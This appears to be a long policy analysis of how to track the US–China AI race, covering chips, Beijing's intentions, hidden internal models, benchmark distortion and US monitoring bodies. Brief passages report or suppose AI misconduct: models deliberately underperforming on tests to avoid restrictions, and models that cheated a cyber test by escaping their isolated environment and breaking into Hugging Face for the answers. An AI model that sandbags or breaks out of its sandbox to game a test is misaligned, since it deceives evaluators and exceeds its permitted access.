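Companies that buy smuggled chips can pay one and a half to two times the normal price, which shows how badly they want them. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, about as much computing power as China's entire rented pool. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. Some of this demand may have little to do with frontier models. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia,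 gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is ByteDance, which needs computing power to recommend videos as well as to train AI.

Unlike the companies, Beijing has favoured domestic chips over imports. In July 2025 the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls, and China then restricted imports of it. Chinese authorities also offer lower taxes and cheaper electricity and water to data centres that use domestic chips. A government that expected the contest to be settled within two years would probably take every chip it could get. Beijing's decision is therefore evidence against a sprint for the frontier, but it is consistent with a longer race in which Huawei eventually replaces Nvidia.

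### Money, training runs and people

Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China (The Next Web, 2026). This 23-fold gap overstates the difference, since China also invests through government funds. The gap in capital spending by big technology companies is smaller. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections for 2026 of about $764 billion for five American companies and $102 billion for four Chinese ones. Neither comparison isolates spending on frontier training, because both include data centres that serve ordinary customers.

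Low spending is also ambiguous, because a company may want to race but be unable to buy enough chips or lack the revenue to pay for them. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The state could choose to make up some of the difference, so large new subsidies for training would be stronger evidence of a race than a rise in total investment.

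The size of training runs would reveal more, but outsiders rarely know it. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no sign of the hardware behind at least 40% of top models. Z.ai was the only notable laboratory whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, looked for traces of the hardware in the models themselves. His analysis suggests that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

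Horinger is probably big enough for a very large training run. Epoch AI puts its speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second. If a developer used 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the speed, and kept the chips busy a third of the time, a 90-day run would come to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly ten times the estimate for GPT-4. The developer would have to link buildings in two separate zones and turn away other users. A larger stock of chips would still matter for experiments, further training and serving customers, but Horinger's size alone doesn't prove that China can't train a frontier model.

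Chinese companies have made claims about their domestic chips that outsiders can't confirm. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train on them. DeepSeek may be putting its customers first, or it may want to free its Nvidia chips for training, so outsiders can learn little from the purchase alone.

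Hiring may be a better guide to intent than chips, because the United States can't stop Chinese companies from raising salaries. According to Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, including Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

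A government running a crash programme could afford to pay a few thousand researchers far more, so the pay gap is some evidence that Beijing isn't running one. It is weaker evidence about Chinese companies, because they have less revenue than their American rivals. Qian notes another obstacle, a shortage of computing power that leaves researchers in China less free to try new ideas.

Secrecy is harder to measure. Companies that use smuggled chips have a reason not to describe their hardware, whether they are trying to lead or just to keep up. It would be stronger evidence of a race if several leading laboratories stopped releasing their weights at about the same time, particularly if their researchers also stopped publishing or travelling. Chinese laboratories still release many of their best models, which would be unlikely if they were part of a secret national project.

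### What Beijing writes and says

China's official plans emphasize adoption. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a strategy of spreading open models through industry and using factory data to improve them. Beijing has made data a formal "factor of production" and lets companies count it as an asset on their balance sheets. American export controls do little to stop this strategy because they mainly target the chips developers need for training.

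Plans are uncertain evidence of intent. Qian warns that Americans often mistake ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements. Analysts could also underestimate China's ambitions by taking documents that stress adoption at face value, since officials may be playing down a frontier goal they don't have the chips to reach. A plan is stronger evidence when Beijing gives up something to carry it out, as it did when it restricted H20 imports.

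In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually stark warning about frontier AI. 青原 (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 also warned that during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. This describes something close to the superintelligence in Sullivan and Feldman's framework.

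Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The wording was not accidental, since Qiushi's website repeated it eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract on the challenges of governing AI.

The warning takes up only one sentence of a long essay. The rest covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the damage that 青原 attributes to export controls. The essay recommends keeping AI under human control, but also giving companies room to experiment and using AI to strengthen the economy. It suggests that countries start cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief, and it doesn't propose slowing frontier training.

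Chinese officials had been moving towards this language for two years. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework in which regulators said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In the 2025 version, they added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence. In the 2026 version, they warned that AI had already shown a self-accelerating trend, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

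But the official message changes when the warnings come from Americans. In September, after the heads of several American AI companies called for a slower pace, a *China Daily* editorial dismissed the proposal as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, told CNA two months before the *Qiushi* essay that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently.

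The essay is some evidence that senior people in Beijing take superintelligence seriously. It is much weaker evidence that China is racing, because a leader who fears an intelligence explosion might try to build superintelligence first or try to stop everyone from building it. Xu, of Huawei, instead wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry Americans, and suggested that its developers "may need to speed up".

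### Racing without chips, or putting adoption first?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei treats China as a competitor that would take the lead if it could. He argues that if American companies slow down by more than their current lead, projects associated with the Communist Party "will pull ahead". CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also describes the pursuit of very advanced AI as the real reason for the dispute over chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that China's chip shortage will worsen as demand grows. It estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029, and could help its laboratories close the gap.

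This account explains the smuggling, the rented Blackwell chips and the applications for more than a million H200s. It explains less well why Beijing would turn away H20s and leave its domestic chips spread across so many sites.

In written testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan described China as running "several different AI races". DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, he wrote, but policymakers and most of the industry concentrate on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a reason this might be sensible. The most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025, so a country might gain little from spending heavily on a brief lead.

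Chan attributes China's course partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to shortages of computing power and capital. If the shortages matter most, China could change course once it had more chips.

The claim that Beijing favours adoption has more support than the claim that it plans to copy American breakthroughs later. Chinese companies have followed American ones closely, and many have distilled American models, but a company with too few chips would do that even if it hoped to lead. To show that copying is the plan, analysts would need to find a case where Beijing or a major laboratory passed up a realistic chance to move ahead.

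Analysts would expect to see small data centres, close copying and a lot of construction whether China was racing for the frontier or putting adoption first. They therefore need to look for events to which China would respond differently under each strategy.

| Event | If China is racing but short of chips | If China puts adoption first |
|---|---|---|
| Washington approves large sales of H200s | Beijing lets laboratories buy them and build huge training clusters | Beijing limits imports, or most of the chips go to running existing models |
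| Huawei releases a chip suited to training | A few leading laboratories get most of the supply | Provinces, ministries and ordinary companies share it |
| Rented chips become scarce | Laboratories cut services to customers before they cut training | Laboratories cut training first |
| An American company makes a major breakthrough | The state quickly funds rival projects, including original approaches | Companies wait for a method they can copy |

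The second test may come soon. Huawei says its Ascend 960DT training chip will be available in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Analysts should look at who receives the first 100,000 chips as well as how many Huawei makes. A single large order from a laboratory would be weak evidence, because companies place such orders for commercial reasons. An official instruction to give that laboratory priority over other buyers would be much stronger evidence.

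There is already some evidence on the third. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after it launched Kimi K3, saying it wanted to keep computing power for existing members. The suspension shows a severe shortage, but not whether Moonshot was also protecting its training runs. To tell, analysts would need to know how it divided its chips between training and serving customers before and after.

### If companies and the state want different things

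The evidence so far fits a split between the goals of Chinese companies and those of the state. Several companies appear to want frontier models enough to pay smugglers' prices, while Beijing favours adoption and self-sufficiency. Analysts should assess the two sets of goals separately. Otherwise they might treat the companies' purchases as evidence of a government plan, or the government's plans as proof that the companies aren't pursuing the frontier.

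American laboratories reached the frontier largely on private money, and Chinese companies could try to do the same without much help from the state. But Chinese companies have far less of that money, and their government can refuse them imported chips or steer them towards Huawei's. A privately funded race would probably keep China close behind the United States, but would be less likely to put it ahead unless someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

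A split would also shorten the warning time. Because some companies would already be trying to reach the frontier, Beijing could give one or two experienced laboratories priority for chips, electricity and money instead of building a programme from nothing. That would make it easier for China to start racing as abruptly as Sullivan and Feldman expect. Government orders allocating chips could reveal the change months before a new data centre appeared in satellite images.

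The Chinese government's position matters more to American diplomats than the companies' positions do. If Beijing isn't committed to winning at the frontier, it might accept limits on training that Chinese laboratories would dislike, and it has the power to impose them. American export controls would still restrain the companies that want to race, but they also give Beijing another reason to build up Huawei.

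## Why are the signals so easy to misread?

Mistakes in tracking AI are more dangerous when they all push estimates in the same direction, because extra evidence then makes an estimate look firmer without making it more accurate. By contrast, if one analyst counts too many chips in a data centre and another counts too few, their average may be about right. Mistakes that push in the same direction affect all three of Sullivan and Feldman's questions, because the people who know most about AI progress, copying and China's plans often have reasons to hide or exaggerate what they know.

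### The best models may be out of sight

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and most mathematicians believed that the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model proved that for infinitely many values of *n* it can reach n^(1+δ), for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI had not built the model specially for mathematics, so the result was evidence of AI progress in general. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, but outsiders couldn't test the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that two months later it was still unreleased and OpenAI had pulled it back over safety concerns.

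In December, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This discovery may matter more, but the companies revealed even less about it. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and "exact discovery timelines". Without the dates, analysts can't tell how long this ability has existed or place it on a trend. But because two companies reached it separately, it is probably within reach of any developer with similar models.

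The delay between having a model and releasing it varies widely. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck recalls that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release and kept o1 secret for about ten months. For Claude Mythos Preview, the gap between internal use and the announcement was six weeks. Buck guesses that access to one company's secrets is now worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future.

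Competition currently pushes companies to release models quickly. Buck expects this to change if AI speeds up one company's research so much that it no longer fears its rivals. The public would then be furthest behind when progress was fastest. The gap between unreleased and public models may already be growing. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays a November report that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than their public ones.

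Hidden models also distort the capability lag, in a way that analysts can write down:

true lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose a Chinese model comes out four months after the American model it matches. If the American company had held its model back for one to seven months, and the Chinese company for up to two, the true lag is between three and 11 months. Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate for open-weight models probably understates the real gap if the leading closed laboratories have better models they haven't released.

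A delay makes measurements of AI progress late, but it distorts the apparent pace only if its length changes. If companies cut the delay from seven months to one over a year, the public would see 18 months of progress in 12, and progress would seem to have sped up by half.

Governments could fix much of this by asking developers about their internal models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments generally lack basic information about the models that companies use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, either publicly or in confidence to regulators. Intelligence analysts would also want to know when each model finished training. However, American disclosure rules would not reveal models inside Chinese laboratories.

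### Choosing what outsiders see

Companies tend to announce successes. OpenAI tested its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but the announcement covers one that it solved and gives no count of failures. A model with only a 2% chance of solving each of 50 such problems would have a 64% chance of solving at least one. The proof is real, and no earlier model had managed anything like it, but it reveals little about how often the model succeeds. OpenAI also published its models' success rates on this problem with different amounts of computing. Those rates are more useful to an analyst, but they cover only one problem, which was chosen after the success.

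Companies also have a financial reason to be selective. Sullivan and Feldman observe that many leading American laboratories are betting on superintelligence. A laboratory that needs investors to make the same bet will probably describe its latest advance as a step towards superintelligence whether or not it is one, so the description has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is weak evidence of progress.

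Actions a company takes at its own expense are better evidence than its statements. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved up their deadline for replacing their own vulnerable cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Few companies would take on that much work for publicity, so the new deadline supports their claim more strongly than the wording of their statement.

Governments can also influence what companies reveal. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted US officials closely about what to disclose and when. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked them to suspend their cryptography research. They appear to have continued it. If they had quietly stopped, outsiders would have seen no new discoveries and might have concluded that the models had reached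 their limits.

A rival state might mislead analysts about its progress or its motives. Sullivan and Feldman warn that China could race in secret or release models to spur American spending, but they give no example of either. Even a release meant to spur spending would require a real model, so analysts can test its abilities as usual and doubt only the motive. To judge the motive, they should ask who paid for the training and what the developer gave up to do it. If an ordinary company could expect to profit from the release, analysts have little reason to look for a hidden strategy.

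### Tests that measure only part of a model's ability

A model's score depends partly on how much work the tester lets it do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. These budgets counted everything the model read and wrote. A model that ran short of room could summarise its earlier work and continue, and it could submit up to 999 answers. The table gives the average gains on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

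| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

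The gains in software are small partly because the budgets were already large. Terminal-Bench's budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. HealthBench's budget, by contrast, rose more than 600-fold with almost no effect.

These gains may overstate what an ordinary user would get. In half the runs on these five benchmarks, the model received feedback after each attempt on whether its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with that feedback and only 9 without it. Users rarely have such feedback on real problems, although a programmer can at least see whether code runs. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

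Newer models usually scored higher with large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. An agency that tested every generation with the same small budget could therefore miss some of the progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at equal budgets. For intelligence analysts, these scores would also indicate what different actors could achieve, from a criminal with little money at the bottom of the range to a state at the top.

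Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. If one team tests an American model with its best scaffold and another tests a Chinese model with its own, the comparison is partly between scaffolds, as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out. For this reason, METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. Even expert testers get different results for the same model. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* notes that CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 79% on a test of abstract reasoning, while the organisation behind the test scored it at 85%. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a claim about ability that omits such details "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

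A model could also do badly on purpose, for example if its training had taught it that revealing a dangerous ability leads to restrictions. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Developers can produce a low score too, by using a small budget, and a company that feared a government delay might be tempted to. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score on unseen questions is that it has one. Testers can try bigger budgets and several scaffolds, then compare the results with what the developer's own staff get from the model in daily work. These checks would not reliably expose a model that hid an ability in every setting.

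### When policy moves the signal

Export controls change the evidence that analysts use to judge whether the controls are working. Suppose Chinese companies openly buy a million American chips in a year. The US government then restricts sales, and the next year the companies buy 200,000 legally and smuggle 500,000. Visible purchases have fallen by 80%, but actual purchases by only 30%. An analyst who sees only customs records might conclude that the controls had nearly succeeded, or that China had lost interest in frontier AI. Controls can also distort purchases before the restrictions take effect, because buyers who expect a ban may stock up and appear to be racing.

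American indicators have the same problem. Sullivan and Feldman argue that export controls have raised the value of American AI companies by holding back their strongest competitors. When officials call leadership in AI a national priority, investors also expect friendlier rules and take bigger risks. Rising investment can look like a sign that the people closest to the technology expect a breakthrough, when some of it is a response to the government's own policies and speeches.

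Policy can even affect release dates. According to a CNBC report carried in July by the Greek news outlet Reporter, the US government temporarily blocked the release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds, and Anthropic negotiated for weeks to restore access. OpenAI said it would limit new models to trusted partners at the government's request. A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases and said all such cooperation was voluntary. On either account, an American model reached the public later for reasons unrelated to the technology. Such delays shorten the gap between American and Chinese public releases, so China would appear to be catching up even if its laboratories had not sped up.

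Agencies can reduce the confusion by writing down, before each policy change takes effect, what they expect to see under each hypothesis. For chip controls, the black-market price would be a useful check on the number of visible sales. The price should rise if Chinese companies still want chips and can't get enough, and fall if they have lost interest. Even then, the effect of the controls is hard to isolate, because analysts can't observe what China would have done without them and Washington often changes several policies at once.

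### What analysts bring to the evidence

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival sees the world as one's own side does. An American analyst who constantly hears about laboratories betting on superintelligence may assume that Beijing is making the same bet, and dismiss Chinese plans for wider adoption of AI as a cover story. National pride can cause a different mistake. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, warned in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that China may well have excellent models in private. He called it "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Americans must have the best ones.

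Anchoring means staying too close to the first number one hears. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead over China at six to nine months. Stanford's AI Index suggested at around the same time that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. Officials may judge both claims by whichever they heard first, so someone who started with Sacks's estimate may treat the index as an outlier. A simple precaution is to have a second team estimate the lag before it sees any earlier figure.

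Political pressure can bias an estimate without anyone lying. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two to eight months behind, depending on the method, and an analyst could defend either figure. An analyst working for a minister committed to chip controls might find the arguments for eight months a little more persuasive. Fixing the method in advance removes most of the freedom to choose between them, although officials can still pressure whoever chooses it.

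Richards Heuer devised a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses to counter some of these habits. Analysts list every plausible explanation, check each piece of evidence against all of them, and look for the explanation with the least evidence against it. People naturally gather support for the explanation they already favour instead. If Chinese models were closing the gap on popular public tests, for example, analysts would have at least three possible explanations to check.

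| Possible evidence | Chinese developers are catching up | They are training for the tests | American companies are holding more back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap narrows on public tests | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The gap stays the same on private tests | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts |
| American companies release models as quickly as before | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| Customers switch to Chinese models for their hardest work | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |

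The first row would make headlines, but it can't help analysts choose between the explanations, so they should spend their time on the other three rows.

### When a measure becomes a target

The evidence for the second row is fairly good. *How far behind are open models* compares open-weight models with closed ones on nine public and eight private benchmarks. It measures how long after a closed model first passes a given score an open-weight model does the same, using scores usually spaced 5% apart. The gap is now about four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, and counting only Chinese open-weight models gives much the same result. The gap has grown on both kinds of benchmark since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

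The likely reason is that developers of open-weight models aim for high public scores. They may leave test questions in their training data, adjust their models until the scores rise, or both. Some of the difference may have other causes. Testers often run the models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions away from Chinese developers, and these companies sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI has also had access to FrontierMath problems, which could have raised closed models' scores on one of the private tests.

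Any number a government acts on can become a target in the same way. If Washington announced it would tighten chip controls whenever the lag fell below six months, a Chinese laboratory could hold back a strong model to avoid tighter controls. The November rule on remote access gives Chinese companies a reason to keep each rented cluster just under the licensing threshold, so a cluster of that size would reveal little about how much computing power its user wants. Agencies can keep some measures secret and regularly replace the public ones, but they then lose the long, consistent series needed to see a trend.

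### What the remedies leave unfixed

Held-out tests stop developers from training on the exact questions, but not on similar tasks. The analysis of open-weight models suggests that this somewhat inflates scores on held-out tests. Testers also can't run these tests on a model they can't access. Keeping the answers secret is becoming harder too. Transformer reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had cheated on a test of cyber skills by escaping their isolated environment and breaking into Hugging Face, which held the answers.

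Independent testers can check a company's claims, but they usually need its permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR did not have to wait for a public release, and the companies could not veto the report. But they could withhold their private information from publication or leave the project without a public announcement. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced some of its decisions, including which redactions to contest. An intelligence agency could add sources that don't depend on a company's goodwill, such as satellite images and intercepted messages. It would need to check that two reports don't come from the same original source.

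A red team plays the part of the rival or attacks its own side's reasoning. An agency could ask one to plan how Beijing would hide a huge training run, then look for the traces that the plan would leave. It could ask another to design a model release that would frighten Washington into wasting money. But a red team of American analysts may assume that Chinese leaders think like Americans, and senior officials can ignore the team's findings.

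Comparing competing hypotheses works only if the true explanation is on the list. Analysts who share an assumption tend to rate the evidence the same way, and a rival who knows which evidence they value can try to plant some. The technique is best at exposing evidence that is often cited but doesn't help analysts choose between explanations.

Stating in advance what would count against a view makes it harder to explain away contrary evidence, as analysts did with Iraq. Someone who thinks public models are close to the true frontier could write, "I will change my mind if a company reveals an ability that it had for more than six months before any public model did." This test is fair only if companies publish the dates. The cryptography discovery may meet the condition, but outsiders can't tell. The analyst should therefore record the test as unresolved and widen the estimate of how far the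 public evidence trails the best models.

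## Who does the monitoring, and what can they see?

American intelligence agencies mainly watch foreigners, but American companies hold the best evidence of how fast AI is advancing. Developers test new models and use them internally before outsiders hear of them. A CIA analyst might face fewer legal obstacles to getting internal test results from a Chinese laboratory than from an American one.

The agencies' basic rules come from Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. It gives companies incorporated in the United States the same protected status as citizens, so agencies can't spy on OpenAI just to learn how capable its next model is. They can read what the company publishes and accept whatever it agrees to share. The FBI can also investigate if it suspects that foreign spies have infiltrated the company. For most questions about American AI, though, the agencies depend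 on what companies choose to disclose.

This affects Sullivan and Feldman's three questions unequally. China's intentions are an ordinary subject for foreign intelligence, while the pace of progress is mostly a question about a few firms in California. Estimating the capability lag requires evidence from both countries, because an agency with good sources in Beijing but none in San Francisco could know exactly what Chinese models can do and still misjudge how far they are behind American ones.

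The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, strengthened foreign monitoring by requiring the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI, from chips and data centres to models and government policies. It contains no similar instruction to follow progress at American laboratories. It tells agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies, but the purpose is to protect American models from theft and distillation. Officials who help a laboratory vet its staff or secure its data centres may learn a good deal about its models, but the companies have no duty to tell them how fast those models are improving.

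### Who can see what

President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a partial view of unreleased American models on 2 June 2026. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) provides for classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

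Thirty days is short compared with the roughly seven months between GPT-4's pretraining and its release. The access period depends on a planned release, and a company might never plan one for a model that only its own researchers use. Those internal models matter most to an analyst who wants to know whether AI is speeding up AI research. The tests also cover only cyber abilities.

It is hard to tell how well the arrangement works. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records, sued for them and received 132 pages, but these reveal the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

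By May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models from five major*. Developers also gave it versions with weaker safeguards, which let testers see abilities that the public versions would refuse to use.

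The Pentagon learns about AI models mainly as a customer. By January 2028 it must assess the major AI systems it uses. But Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that "major" excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year in the department and systems used only for research. The assessments could therefore miss the most advanced models, which may have few users at first.

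Outside evaluators such as METR can have more access to a company than most officials do, but only when the company invites them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC) to Provide Accreditation, Funding* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose.

| Who is watching | What they can see | What they are likely to miss |
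|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign chips, data centres, communications and people | Progress inside American laboratories |
| NSA, under the June order | Cyber abilities of models that developers submit | Models for internal use, and abilities outside cyber |
| CAISI | Models from American developers with agreements, and released Chinese models | Models that developers don't submit, and private Chinese ones |
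| The Pentagon | Models that it uses | Most models that are not yet for sale |
| Outside evaluators such as METR | Internal models, if the company invites them | Companies that decline or withdraw |

### CAISI's job and its troubles

CAISI's official tasks are close to what Sullivan and Feldman want done. Under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, it is supposed to evaluate frontier models for national security risks with their developers, and to study Chinese models and publish the results where appropriate. It is also supposed to assess how American and rival systems compare, how widely people are adopting foreign AI, and the state of international competition. Under a separate recommendation, its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would build AI into the standard methods for responding to cyber incidents, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA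 Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

CAISI has had trouble doing this in public. In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order assigned a new group to work that the centre was already doing. The centre still published tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. But by November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

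In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. The centre gets $10 million a year, much less than its British counterpart, according to an Associated Press story summarised in Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

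The same Associated Press investigation, carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), found that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings that embarrass the industry. It could also influence the centre's comparisons with China. Outsiders could compare the tests CAISI published with other results and point out which testing choices mattered, but they can't do this with a classified assessment.

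Some secrecy seems reasonable, because a detailed report on how well a model attacks computer networks could help criminals choose their tools, and published tests soon lose their value. But CAISI could withhold the test questions and still publish the scores, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### The committee that Section 1535 requires

Congress requires the Pentagon by law to think about where AI is heading. Section 1535 of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), directed the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and most other members are deputy heads of the armed services or senior Pentagon officials.

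Two of the committee's tasks bear directly on strategic assumptions. It must analyse how the technologies that could lead to AGI are likely to develop over several time horizons. It must also assess the direction America's adversaries are taking with AI, including any attempt to build AGI. Other tasks concern the Pentagon's use of advanced AI and its defences against other countries' use of it.

The deputy secretary must report the findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. Publication would be unusual, since the intelligence community currently gives the public little more than a page a year on AI. The law doesn't require the report to give probabilities and list what would change them, but doing so would let outsiders check it later.

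As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so its silence is only weak evidence that it missed the April deadline. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked for a staff briefing within 60 days on the department's plans.

Even a committee that started on time might struggle. It has no staff or budget of its own and is required to meet only once every three months, which allows perhaps three or four meetings before the report is due. Its members have demanding full-time jobs and may hand the work to subordinates, who can draft a report but can't settle a dispute between the services. The law gives the committee no power to demand information from AI companies. All its members come from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA but not the CIA.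 The committee expires on 31 December 2027, so it has only the 11 months after the report to revise its forecast, and Congress did not ask for a second one.

### What Congress considered in 2026

In June 2026, Harrigan (2026), a North Carolina congressman, proposed a more permanent arrangement in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would run a team that continuously monitored progress towards AGI in China and other rival countries. The team would produce a classified assessment at least once a year and keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes, including the people involved and the dates by which each might succeed. It would also judge whether American export controls were working.

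The amendment would have the Pentagon define tiers of AGI to guide what intelligence agencies collect. The definitions would focus on the abilities that matter most for security, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and research that produces stronger AI. If one tier were "does most AI research without human direction", collectors could work out in advance what signs to look for in a Chinese laboratory at that level. It might need fewer new researchers, for example, while using more chips for experiments. Without a shared definition, one agency might report that China had nearly reached AGI while another, using the same evidence, reported that it was nowhere close.

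Harrigan's plan also tries to solve the staffing problem. At least half of the technical staff working on AGI would need graduate training or equivalent experience in a relevant field, and some would spend 90 days or more in leading laboratories. These secondments would let officials learn lawfully about frontier AI in the United States, since the companies would have agreed to them. But a company might be less open if it expected its visitors to report what they saw.

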